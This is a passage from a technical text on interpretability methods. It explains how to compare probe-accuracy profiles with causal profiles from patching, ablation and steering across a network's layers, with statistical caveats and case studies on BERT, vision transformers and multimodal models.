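A sets how much of each stream the layer reads, B mixes the streams, and C distributes the layer's update among them. The full layer state is now all of Y, so a probe on r can miss information that this layer doesn't read but a later one does. Setting the update F(r) to zero keeps the mixing by B, while passing Y on unchanged removes it, so a claim about the effect of skipping a layer has to specify which the researcher did. Old information also no longer stays in place by default, because B can move it between streams or weaken it even when the update is zero. *Attention Latent Feedback*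 (2026) describes a more recent version that restricts how the streams may mix.

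## Comparing the two rankings of layers and explaining a mismatch

An information profile and a causal profile can differ because the network doesn't use information in the layers where it is easiest to read, or because the researcher measured two different things. A comparison can't separate these explanations unless the profiles differ only in the kind of measurement.

### Fix what both profiles measure

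To be comparable, both profiles have to use the same variable, dataset, token position and object, either the layer state or the layer update. If a probe averages over all the tokens of a review while the patching experiment alters only the last one, the profiles may differ just because of the token positions.

Results from probing the state should be compared with results from patching the same state at the same token. Results from ablating an update should be compared with those from a probe on that update, or with the gain in probe score from one layer to the next.

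Interventions, like probes, need separate data for the final measurement. For example, the 2026 paper *What Does Activation Steering Control?* fixes the steering direction, layer, position and strength before any test.

### Match the size of the change

State lengths change with depth, so a fixed steering strength amounts to a different intervention at each layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the push relative to the typical state at that layer. To keep this ratio constant, one can use

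h(l) ← h(l) + c · ‖h(l)‖ · v

where v is a direction of length 1, ‖h(l)‖ is the length of the state and c is the same at every layer, say 0.1. The raw numbers can be very misleading. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a strength of 60 in a Qwen model and a strength of 2 in a Llama model gave the same relative push, partly because the Qwen model ran in a compressed format that inflates its activations.

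Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how unmatched units can produce an apparent trend. With raw strengths and a fixed layer, steering seemed to work better in larger models, across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the raw steering vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the state's length, with no clear relation to model size. With relative strengths, and with layer and strength chosen on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer significant, although a moderate one remains possible. Changing the output metric or the way of choosing the layer also removed the trend, so the units weren't the only cause. The study compares models, but the same problem arises when comparing layers whose states differ in length.

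Testing several values of c also helps, because the same strength may be best for one layer and too high for another. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with strength and then falls as the steering starts to degrade the output in general.

Ablation and patching have no strength setting, but they can still work better at some layers than at others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that erase or flip a property in BERT's states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Separately trained probes measured *completeness*, how fully the method changed the intended property, and *selectivity*, how little it changed another one (this differs from selectivity in the sense of control tasks). At the last layer, a linear method for flipping the property scored 1.00 on completeness and 0.72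 on selectivity. A method that used the same classifiers to erase the property scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity.

No method was reliable at every layer of BERT. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear flipping method did best in layers 10 to 12. A causal profile made with the linear method alone could therefore rise in the last layers because the method works better there. Reporting completeness and selectivity for each layer would reveal this problem.

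### Add controls for direction, position and layer

Adding any large enough vector to a network's activations will change its output, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), some controls change the direction but keep the token positions, and others keep the direction but apply it to the image background or the question text.

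Random directions alone are too weak a control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), steering a Qwen model with the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But a vector for another task, rescaled to the same length, had an effect of 0.665, so the difference from the random direction does not show that the effect was specific to the target task. The comparison should therefore also include directions that carry real but irrelevant information.

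Some controls check the experimental setup. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patches information about a conversation partner's expertise and reads the result with a probe at the last layer. If the setup is sound, patching at that layer should give an effect near 1, and patching between identical conversations should give 0. The study also leaves out the 20.1% of cases where the two conversations differ too little for the probe to tell them apart, since dividing by a tiny difference would make the normalised effect meaningless.

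A random-layer control shows how much agreement to expect by chance. If the causal profile of a 32-layer network peaks at layer 16, a layer picked at random will be within four layers of the peak 28% of the time. A researcher who uses probe scores to choose a layer can compare the effect at the best-scoring layer with the average effect over all layers.

### Choose a criterion for agreement beforehand

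Researchers mostly use one of three criteria.

The *distance between peaks* is simple and suits the choice of a single layer. But it ignores the rest of both curves and gives little indication of how much worse the chosen layer is than the best one. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the layer chosen by a readability score was sometimes three layers away from the best one for steering Gemma-2-2B. Steering there kept 47% of the best possible effect for one group of concepts, 8% for another and 0.1% for a third. This percentage is more useful than the distance for choosing a layer.

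*Correlation across layers* compares the two curves at every layer. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and one extreme layer can dominate it. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order, so if two layers are neighbours in the ranking, a difference between 98% and 99% counts as much as one between 60% and 85%. Either correlation can be high just because both curves rise with depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between readability and steering effect, pooled over five groups of concepts. The Pearson correlation with depth held constant was 0.51. A relation therefore remained, but depth may not explain the whole drop, because the two coefficients are of different kinds.

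The *overlap of the top k layers* suits someone who uses probing to shortlist layers and then tests them by intervention. If the rankings are unrelated, the expected overlap is k²/L, so two random sets of 8 layers out of 32 share 2 on average. The result can depend heavily on k.

With this many options, a researcher who looks at the data first can usually find a criterion that supports either conclusion. In their study of emotion in multimodal models, Wang and colleagues set their criteria in advance. They would declare a mismatch if either the Pearson correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the correlation was 0.36 at one steering strength and 0.45 at another, too high to count as a mismatch. But the peaks were nine and seven layers apart, which met the distance criterion. They used the distance criterion for the other two models as well.

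Joining the criteria with "or" gave two chances to find a mismatch. The distance threshold is also easy to pass, because two peaks placed at random in a 28-layer network are at least five layers apart 70% of the time. Passing it is therefore evidence against using the probe's peak to find the steering peak, but not evidence that anything causes the gap. Based on the correlation, the same Qwen data could also have been described as showing "moderate agreement".

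### Why a peak means little on a flat curve

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 95% at all 32 layers, and each layer is measured on 400 test examples. Each measurement has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 97% by chance, and it could be any of the 32. Using the same test examples for every layer makes the errors similar, which reduces the inflation, but the location of the peak is still due to chance. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study of a protein-structure network with 48 blocks, avoids using the peak for this reason. One of its alternatives is the earliest layer to reach 90% of the total gain over the first layer's score, though this still depends somewhat on the measured maximum.

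It is more honest to report every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best one. A researcher who needs a single layer can then choose among them on other grounds. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, in the middle of a plateau in probe accuracy, so that half of the network remains to process the change.

A more restricted probe can sometimes reveal differences between layers. In Chameleon-7B, where the full probe scores 1.000 at every layer, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* tested a probe that uses only the state's position along the intervention direction. This probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15 and reached 1.000 at layer 5, where the causal effect was concentrated. It narrowed the search to half the network but would not have identified layer 5 by itself.

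### Why neighbouring layers are not independent samples

A correlation over 32 layers looks like a result from 32 data points, but the state after layer 11 is the state after layer 10 plus one update, and the probes on both use the same examples. If neighbouring values correlate at r₁ in one profile and r₂ in the other, a standard approximation is

effective number of layers = L × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

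With 32 layers and both correlations at 0.9, this gives 3.4 independent units. *EpiKV* (2026), a paper on memory use in language models, approximates the standard error of a Spearman correlation as 1/√n, where n counts only independent units. For 3.4 units the standard error is about 0.55, so a correlation of 0.5 between the profiles would be indistinguishable from zero. The formulas are rough at such small numbers, but they show that a p-value is very unreliable if it treats the 32 layers as independent.

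Shuffling the layers doesn't rule out a high correlation that arises only because neighbouring layers are similar. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* shuffled the steering effects among layers 10,000 times and never got a correlation as high as the real one. But as the paper acknowledges, shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring layers, which makes high correlations rarer than they would be for two smooth but unrelated curves.

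Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured how correlated noise distorts estimates of the depth at which a signal first becomes readable. One rule is to take the first of three consecutive layers where the probe beats a threshold. They simulated a 65-stage network with a weak signal starting at stage 20 and noise correlated at 0.9 between neighbouring stages. This rule gave stage 1, while requiring five consecutive stages gave the right answer.

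They then tested the rules on the protein network with shuffled labels, so any detection was false. They used the same shuffle at all 48 blocks, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring blocks. The three-layer rule gave a false detection in 12–17% of shuffles and the five-layer rule in 4–7%, where the intended rate was 5%. The right number of layers for a rule to use will depend on how strongly a network's layers correlate.

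Resampling the inputs instead of the layers can show how uncertain a comparison is. Each time, one draws inputs with replacement, recomputes both profiles, and records the distance between their peaks or their correlation. Similar inputs should be drawn together, so with film reviews, for instance, one would draw whole films instead of single sentences. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues drew whole protein families instead of single proteins, their intervals became about twice as wide. These intervals describe only one network, so a claim about networks in general needs several networks, each counted as one case.

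### A six-layer example

The numbers below are invented. A probe predicts a binary variable from the state after each layer, and chance accuracy is 0.50. The effect is how much ablating that layer's update lowers the output metric.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Effect of ablating the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
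| 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Accuracy rises at every layer, so its ranks are 1 to 6 from lowest to highest. The ranks of the effects are 6, 4, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 68, which gives a Spearman correlation of

1 − 6 × 68 / (6 × 35) = −0.94

The gains have ranks 5, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The squared differences between these ranks and the effect ranks add up to only 6, so the correlation is +0.83.

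| Criterion | Accuracy against effect | Gain against effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | −0.94 | +0.83 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.90 | +0.21 |
| Distance between peaks | 5 layers | 1 layer |
| Overlap of the top 2 layers | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Overlap of the top 3 layers | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same data could support both the claim that the layers with the most information matter least and the claim that the layers that add the most information matter most. The negative correlation comes from comparing a state, the information present at a layer, with an update, what that layer adds. Layer 6, for example, inherits most of its 0.99 from earlier layers. Gain and ablation both concern what a single layer adds, so comparing them is fairer.

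The Spearman correlation of +0.83 is fragile too. The Pearson correlation is only 0.21, because layer 1 has by far the largest effect but not the largest gain. The gain of 0.10 at layer 1 also depends on the assumption that a probe on the embeddings would score 0.50. If it scored 0.60, layer 1 would have no gain and the Spearman correlation would drop to 0.09.

The correlation also depends on how gain is measured. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 is a gain of only one percentage point, but it halves the number of errors. Measuring gain as the share of remaining errors that a layer removes gives a correlation of −0.12. Even if the six layers were independent, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.83 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. These data can't rule out either agreement or a modest mismatch.

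### Causes of a real mismatch

If the profiles still differ after a like-for-like comparison, the next step is to find out why. Each cause in the table would produce a different result in some further experiment.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Information left over after use | Probe scores stay high in late layers, but changing the variable there does little | Change the variable at one layer after another. The effect should fade with depth while the probe score stays high |
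| Information not yet used | An early layer has a high probe score but little direct effect on the output | Change the variable there and record later updates. They should respond, and the output should follow |
| A nonlinear code the probe misses | A linear probe scores low, but changing the layer has a large effect | Train a small nonlinear probe, with a control task. Its score should be clearly higher at that layer |
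| Redundant copies or self-repair | Probe scores are high, but no single ablation does much | Ablate layers in groups, and compare direct with total effects |
| The wrong token position | The probe and the intervention each work, but at different tokens | Make both measurements at every token and layer |
| No remaining route to the output | The variable is readable at a token, but nothing done to that token matters | Replace the token's whole state. If the output doesn't change, check whether later attention still reads from that token |
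| An off-distribution intervention | The effect is large but erratic, or random directions work as well | Compare the altered states with natural ones, and repeat with a state from a real input |
| A probe reading a correlate | Probe scores are high, but changing what the probe reads does little | Test the probe on data where the two variables are independent |

A mismatch can have several causes at once. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an example in vision transformers that count objects. In the last layers, the count is left over in the object tokens and can still be read there, but patching those tokens has little effect, apparently because attention no longer carries the count to the token that produces the answer.

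A layer may still matter even if steering along a probe's direction there has no effect. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that steering along the probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, while patching whole states had an effect concentrated at particular layers. The probe may have found a direction the model doesn't use, but patching can't show which part of the state the model does use, because it changes the whole state at once. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe directions and differences between averages classified a medical language model's failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), even though their geometry differed. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't identify which direction to intervene on.

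Researchers can also remove the directions a probe uses and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing a few of the probe's directions hardly affected the model's accuracy, while removing random ones reduced it substantially, so the model barely relied on what the probe detected. To test more directly whether a probe is detecting a correlate, Canby and colleagues selected sentences in which the subject's grammatical number was independent of a nearby noun's, as with "boy" and "keys" in "the boy with the keys". A probe trained on such sentences can't use one noun's number to predict the other's.

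Testing for a nonlinear code requires comparing a nonlinear probe with a trained linear one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* instead compares a nonlinear probe with the model's own output matrix. On geography prompts, the probe scored 100% and the matrix 28%. Part of such a gap could come from a linear code in a direction that the output matrix doesn't decode. In the medical study, small neural-network probes classified no better than linear ones, so a hidden nonlinear code is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch there.

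To detect redundancy, Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing every combination. To apply this to layers, one ablates the layer with the largest effect, measures the remaining layers again while it is ablated, and repeats. A backup layer that was inactive at first should then show an effect.

A state can easily pass a check on each coordinate and still be off-distribution, because the combination of values may never occur naturally. *Rule vs.Consequence* found that 94.2% of the coordinates of its steered states were within three standard deviations of their usual values, compared with the 99.7% expected for a normal distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* points out that a departure from natural states is also not always harmful, because the effect depends on how the rest of the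 network responds. Repeating the intervention with states from real inputs is therefore more informative than any distance measure alone.

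## Tests that probe a layer and then patch it or remove what was decoded

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe reads by probing a state and then intervening on it. In 2018, researchers ranked single neurons by the information they held and then ablated them in that order. Two 2021 papers extended the idea to whole states. One compared probes with *interchange interventions*, which swap a state between two inputs and check the new output against a prediction. The other, by Elazar and colleagues, introduced *amnesic probing*, which tests whether removing a decoded property from a state changes the network's behaviour.

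### Swapping a state and predicting the result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think one location in the network holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the activations at that location from the second run into the first. If we are right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is activation patching with a stricter criterion, because the output has to change to one particular value.

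They applied the method to a BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of the variables was the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences, for example that every "odd idea" is an "idea". Probes could read this relation at nearly all the layers and tokens tested, and correcting the scores with a control task made no qualitative difference. Swaps produced the predicted answers at only a few locations, most often at layer 4 on the token for the adjective in the first sentence's object. Integrated gradients gave results consistent with the swaps.

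The results differ partly because a probe succeeds wherever the relation is readable, while a swap at one token can fail to change the answer just because later layers use a second copy at another token. The swaps show that few single locations determine the answer, but other locations could still contribute to it.

### Removing a decoded property

Amnesic probing requires a way to delete one property from a state and leave the rest alone. A common choice is *iterative nullspace projection*. One trains a linear classifier to predict the property and takes its weight vector w. Apart from a constant, the classifier's output depends only on the component of the state along w, so one subtracts that component:

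h ← h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Every altered state now lies in the nullspace of w, the set of states for which w · h = 0, so the classifier gives the same output for all of them. But another classifier may find the property in a different direction. Researchers therefore train a second classifier on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat this for a chosen number of rounds.

For example, let the state be (s, s, t), where s is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and t is the number of another noun nearby, which usually matches the subject's number in the training sentences. If the first classifier uses only the first copy of s, the projection leaves (0, s, t), and the subject's number is as decodable as before. The second round leaves (0, 0, t). A third classifier can still beat chance by using t, so a third round deletes t too. The projection therefore has to be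 repeated enough times to remove the property, but extra rounds can delete other properties.

### How complete and selective removals are

Canby and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with their completeness and selectivity scores. BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They changed the number of the subject ("boy") and wanted to leave the number of the nearby noun ("keys") alone. If p is the probability that a judge (one of their separately trained probes) assigns to "plural" after the removal, then

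completeness of a removal = average of 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

For methods that erase grammatical number, completeness is 1 if the judge gives singular and plural equal probability, and 0 if it gives all the probability to one of them. For methods that flip the number, completeness is the probability that the judge gives to the new value. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method that changes nothing scores 0 even though it is perfectly selective.

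The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erases the directions of successive linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the directions whose loss most hurts the best linear classifier | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
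| AlterRep | Flips the number, using the classifiers from nullspace projection | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flips it with one gradient step against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Flips it with many small gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Flips it with a combination of attacks on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

A completeness of 0.33 is poor because it means the judge still assigned one of the two numbers a probability of about 83%, on average, after the removal. The judges in the table are nonlinear, so they can detect some of the information that a linear method leaves behind. With linear judges, both erasing methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity.

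Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure has low completeness because it creates states that no real sentence would produce. If BERT's representation of "boy" is changed to plural, the new state corresponds to a sentence about boys, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The probes that measure completeness were never trained on such states, so their results may be unreliable, and some of the low completeness could be measurement error.

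The two erasing methods were the least reliable at nearly all of BERT's 12 layers. The subject's number was there to remove at every layer, since the judges decoded it with at least 89.7% accuracy. Two of the nonlinear flipping methods, applied at layer 4, achieved the best balance between completeness and selectivity of any method at any layer.

Incomplete removal can look like evidence that a network doesn't use a property. BERT normally chooses the right verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep and nullspace projection use the same classifiers, but AlterRep made BERT choose wrongly in nearly every case at most intervention strengths, while nullspace projection had a less consistent effect. Canby and colleagues intervened only at BERT's last layer in this test, so they did not produce a causal profile.

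### A counting network with mismatches in both directions

Patching avoids some of these difficulties because it uses states from real inputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares it with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes. The model divides each image into square patches and gives each patch a token, and an additional CLS token gathers information from the whole image. Each image contains 1 to 10 shapes, which are either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three. The model counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

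The researchers trained linear probes to read the number of shapes in an image from a token on a shape, a token on the empty background and the CLS token. They then patched tokens between pairs of images with different counts.

| Layers | Count readable from a shape's token? | Effect of patching a shape's token | Count readable from CLS? | Effect of patching CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hardly | Adds or removes that shape from the count | Hardly | None |
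| Middle | Partly | Shifts the answer towards the other image's count | Above 90% | None |
| Final | Above 90% | None | Yes | Switches the answer to the other image's count |

The middle layers gave the most surprising result. One image had a square and a rectangle, and another had only the square. Copying the square's token from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was already there and the copy added no shape. The square's token must hold something about the total count, although the probe could not read the count from it accurately.

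The probe had a harder task than the patch, however. It had to pick the right count out of ten after training on about 750 images, while the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. Tests with more shapes suggest that the tokens hold a rough count. In one test, the researchers patched from an image with a rectangle and three squares into an image with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens raised the answer to 2 at layers 7 to 9 (counting from 1). Copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 at layers 7 and 8. Copying the tokens for the rectangle and any two squares never gave the correct total of 4. A probe that only had to distinguish one shape from several might have done well at these layers.

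The researchers patched 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern, but all in a single trained network.

### Effects that the architecture fixes in advance

In the final layers, the count can be decoded from the shapes' tokens, but patching those tokens has no effect. This is partly a result of how the network is built. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the CLS token from the last layer, and tokens can influence each other only through attention. Patching a shape's token after the last attention step therefore cannot change the output, whatever the token contains.

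Replacing the CLS token after the last layer, by contrast, always transfers the other image's answer, just as replacing the last token's state does in a language model. Both results would also occur in a network with random weights. If the patches at layer 12 came after attention, the results there follow from the architecture and are not evidence of how this network counts.

The architecture cannot explain the results at layers 10 and 11, because a patched token can still influence CLS through the remaining attention steps. In the test with four shapes, patching had already stopped working at layer 10. The researchers' explanation is that attention no longer carries the count to CLS by then. Another possible explanation is that replacing one token leaves many copies of the count intact, since in the final layers the count can also be read from the empty background. Blocking attention from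 the shapes' tokens to CLS, one layer at a time, would test the first explanation, and patching all the tokens except CLS together would test the second.

The researchers tentatively suggest a different explanation for the null result for CLS in the middle layers. A probe can read the count from CLS there, but the shapes' tokens still come from the original image, so later attention can overwrite the transplanted count with the original one. If they are right, the count in CLS is still provisional at that stage, and a probe cannot detect that.

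### Removing a variable after its last use

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses a task simple enough that the researchers know what it requires. The input is a sequence of nested brackets of many types, such as ( [ { } ] ), and each closing bracket has to match the most recent one that is still open. The *depth* is the number of brackets open at a given point, which in this example goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The models have two layers, each with one attention head. On pairs of brackets at least 10 positions apart, the basic models get 98.2–100% of the closing brackets right.

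A linear probe could decode depth from the basic model, with predictions that correlated with the true depth at r = 0.67. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, the probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variance, but removing its depth directions from these models' states did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket in the second layer lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position.

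The accuracy measure favours this outcome, because the right closing bracket depends on the type of the last open bracket and not on how many brackets are open. A fairer test of depth would have checked whether the model closes a bracket when it reaches the maximum depth, where it can't open another.

The probes read the output of the last layer, after all attention has finished, so removing the depth directions there cannot show whether attention used them earlier.

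Another experiment suggests that the network used the decoded geometry. Attention compares a *query* vector, computed from the state of the token that is reading, with a *key* vector from each token it could read. The researchers removed the probes' directions from both vectors. The share of attention on the matching bracket, normally about 0.98 or more, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32. They did not measure accuracy here, but the blocking experiment shows how much accuracy depends on this attention.

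So the variables that seemed unused in the residual stream probably help the model find the matching bracket. This evidence also has a gap, because the researchers compared these losses with the weak effects of removing the variables from the residual stream, but not with the effects of removing random query and key directions. Removing any set of directions that makes up as much as half of a 64-dimensional space could do damage.

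They did test random directions in the residual stream for *distance*, which is how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. Distance was less readable than depth (r = 0.35).

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The claim that the model can do without the decoded distance holds when up to about eight directions are removed. With 16 removed, the average loss is large and varies greatly. The probe's directions are then no longer irrelevant, though removing them still does less harm than removing random ones.

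The researchers also patched states at the closing bracket. Patching before the second layer's attention recovered none of the correct answers, and patching after it recovered all of them. They point out that the architecture guarantees full recovery after that step, as it does for the CLS token after the last layer. The informative result is the lack of recovery before it, which shows that information about the bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

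The layer that matches brackets can differ between training runs. One additional model reached comparable accuracy by matching them in its first layer instead of its second. The layers involved also varied when the researchers trained the same kind of network to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of four runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run, they had to block it in both layers to get the same drop. A causal profile measured in one network may therefore not hold for another with the same design and comparable accuracy.

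### Probes and interventions aimed at different variables

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports a sharply peaked causal profile alongside a flat probe profile in Chameleon-7B, where a full probe scores 1.000 at all 32 layers. This may look like strong evidence that a layer can hold information without having much influence on behaviour. The study tests whether models trained on images use visual representations when they solve spatial problems stated in words. It removes the component of the layer states along the direction that separates the average text embedding from the average image embedding.

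Removing this direction at layer 5 (counting from 0) lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. At layers 0 to 4, navigation accuracy fell by at most 6 points, and at layers 6 and 7 it fell by about 21. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had no measurable effect.

The probe scored perfectly because it only had to tell navigation prompts from logic prompts, and the two kinds use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "False" in the other. A probe can detect this difference at any depth, so we can't infer from the score where the model represents space.

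The researchers therefore also trained probes on navigation prompts alone. At layer 5, a probe predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the starting point with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. It predicted whether the route ended unusually far from the start with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The direction they removed only weakly predicted either variable, so the flat profile and the peaked one describe different variables in this model.

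Some of the drop may also come from invalid answers. The navigation problems ask whether a route returns to its starting point, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that had lost its spatial information but still answered yes or no should also score near 50%, but Chameleon scored only 42% before the intervention and about 14% after it. Still, the effect depends on the direction removed. In a test on layers 0 to 7, removing equally large components along random directions did not harm navigation more than logic.

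The BAGEL model has separate routes for understanding and generating images, and removing directions selectively harmed navigation only in the generation route. In the understanding route, a probe restricted to the text–image direction told the two tasks apart with 73% accuracy at layer 27, but removing that direction in layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm navigation. Removing 16 directions in this route hurt the control tasks more than the spatial ones (32.3 points against 19.7). In the generation route, removing a single direction hurt navigation 16.8 points more than the controls.

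In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strong causal effect distinguished the two tasks with 54.0% accuracy at layer 8, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Choosing directions by how well they separate the tasks would have missed this direction.

A null result can also come from a badly estimated direction. In Chameleon-30B, a larger version of the first model, the researchers first estimated the text–image direction from the embedding table or from artificial token sequences. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they estimated it again from real images passed through the model's own image encoder, removing it in the middle layers hurt navigation 33.2 points more than logic.

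### Reading the next word instead of the answer

The choice of variable matters just as much when researchers probe a language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a probe that decodes the final answer halfway through the reasoning might be detecting the word the model is about to write, not a decision it has already made.

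The test used puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the state just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate for the first time, when it had not yet named the right one. At layer 32, the last, a probe identified the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 23.4%. A probe trained on the same states to identify the final answer reached only 22.1%, against a baseline of 18.6%. Neither was readable at layer 16, and only the next candidate was readable from layer 20 on.

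The answer probe was 85.7% accurate one token before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, but only 18.2% accurate sixteen tokens before. Someone who saw only the high score could have mistaken it for a sign that the model had decided.

To check whether the answer probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The original states therefore probably don't contain a strong signal of that kind, but the model could encode the answer differently.

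The pattern did not hold when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions. There, the final answer was more readable than the next option the model would mention. At layer 22, the probes beat their baselines by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and 23.0 for the next option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so nobody knows which of these differences reversed the order.

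Han and colleagues then tested what the states control. They first steered layer 20 along the gradient of the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a check, they applied the same steering where the model writes its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so they treated the method as uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it.

Next they swapped whole states at layer 20, replacing the state before a mention of one candidate with the state before a mention of another from the same text. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement state came from a random position. When it came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named the original in 98.2% of cases. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% without a swap, but they had set no limit in advance for what would count as no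 effect.

The paper raises the main objection to this experiment. The state just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers need to write that name, so swapping the whole state is almost bound to change it. The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the state was about to produce. They don't isolate a variable inside the state or show that layer 20 is special. Layer 20 is also the earliest probed layer at which the next candidate is readable, so the swap and the probe agree there. A swap at layer 16 would be more informative, because the probe can't decode the next candidate there. If that swap also changed the name, the candidate would already be present in a form that the probe misses.

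## Tests of whether the best layer to probe is the best layer to steer

Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy saves compute, but it works only if steering has the most effect at the layer where the probe is most accurate. Several studies from 2026 measured probing and steering in the same models. Their results range from close agreement between the best layers for probing and steering to no agreement, partly because they measured steering in different ways.

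### How steering works

Steering with a relative strength adds a push of c · ‖h(l)‖ · v to the layer state, so with c = 0.12 the push is 12% as long as the state at any layer. The direction v can be the difference between two average states or the weight vector of a probe. Researchers usually compute a new direction for each layer, because a concept can lie along different directions at different depths. They typically add the push at every generated token, and often at the end of the prompt too, then score the output.

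Pushes of equal relative length can disturb models to different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that a strength of 0.01 in Gemma 3 12B changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about as much as a strength of 0.1 did in two other models. They therefore compare directions at strengths that produce equal side effects, measured as the average KL divergence between next-token predictions on unrelated sentences with and without the push. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead scale each direction so that a strength of 1 spans the average gap between texts with and without the behaviour. The choice of convention may change how a layer ranks.

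For a small push, the change in the output metric M is approximately

c · ‖h(l)‖ · (g · v)

where g is the gradient of M with respect to the state at layer l. This depends on how the rest of the network responds to a change along v, and not on whether the state varies along v in ordinary runs. In the three-layer network worked by hand earlier, layer 3 contributes nothing, yet adding 1 to the output coordinate after layer 3 raises the output by 1. Successful steering therefore shows that someone can use a layer to change behaviour, but not that the network normally produces the behaviour there.

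### The claim that probing picks the wrong layer

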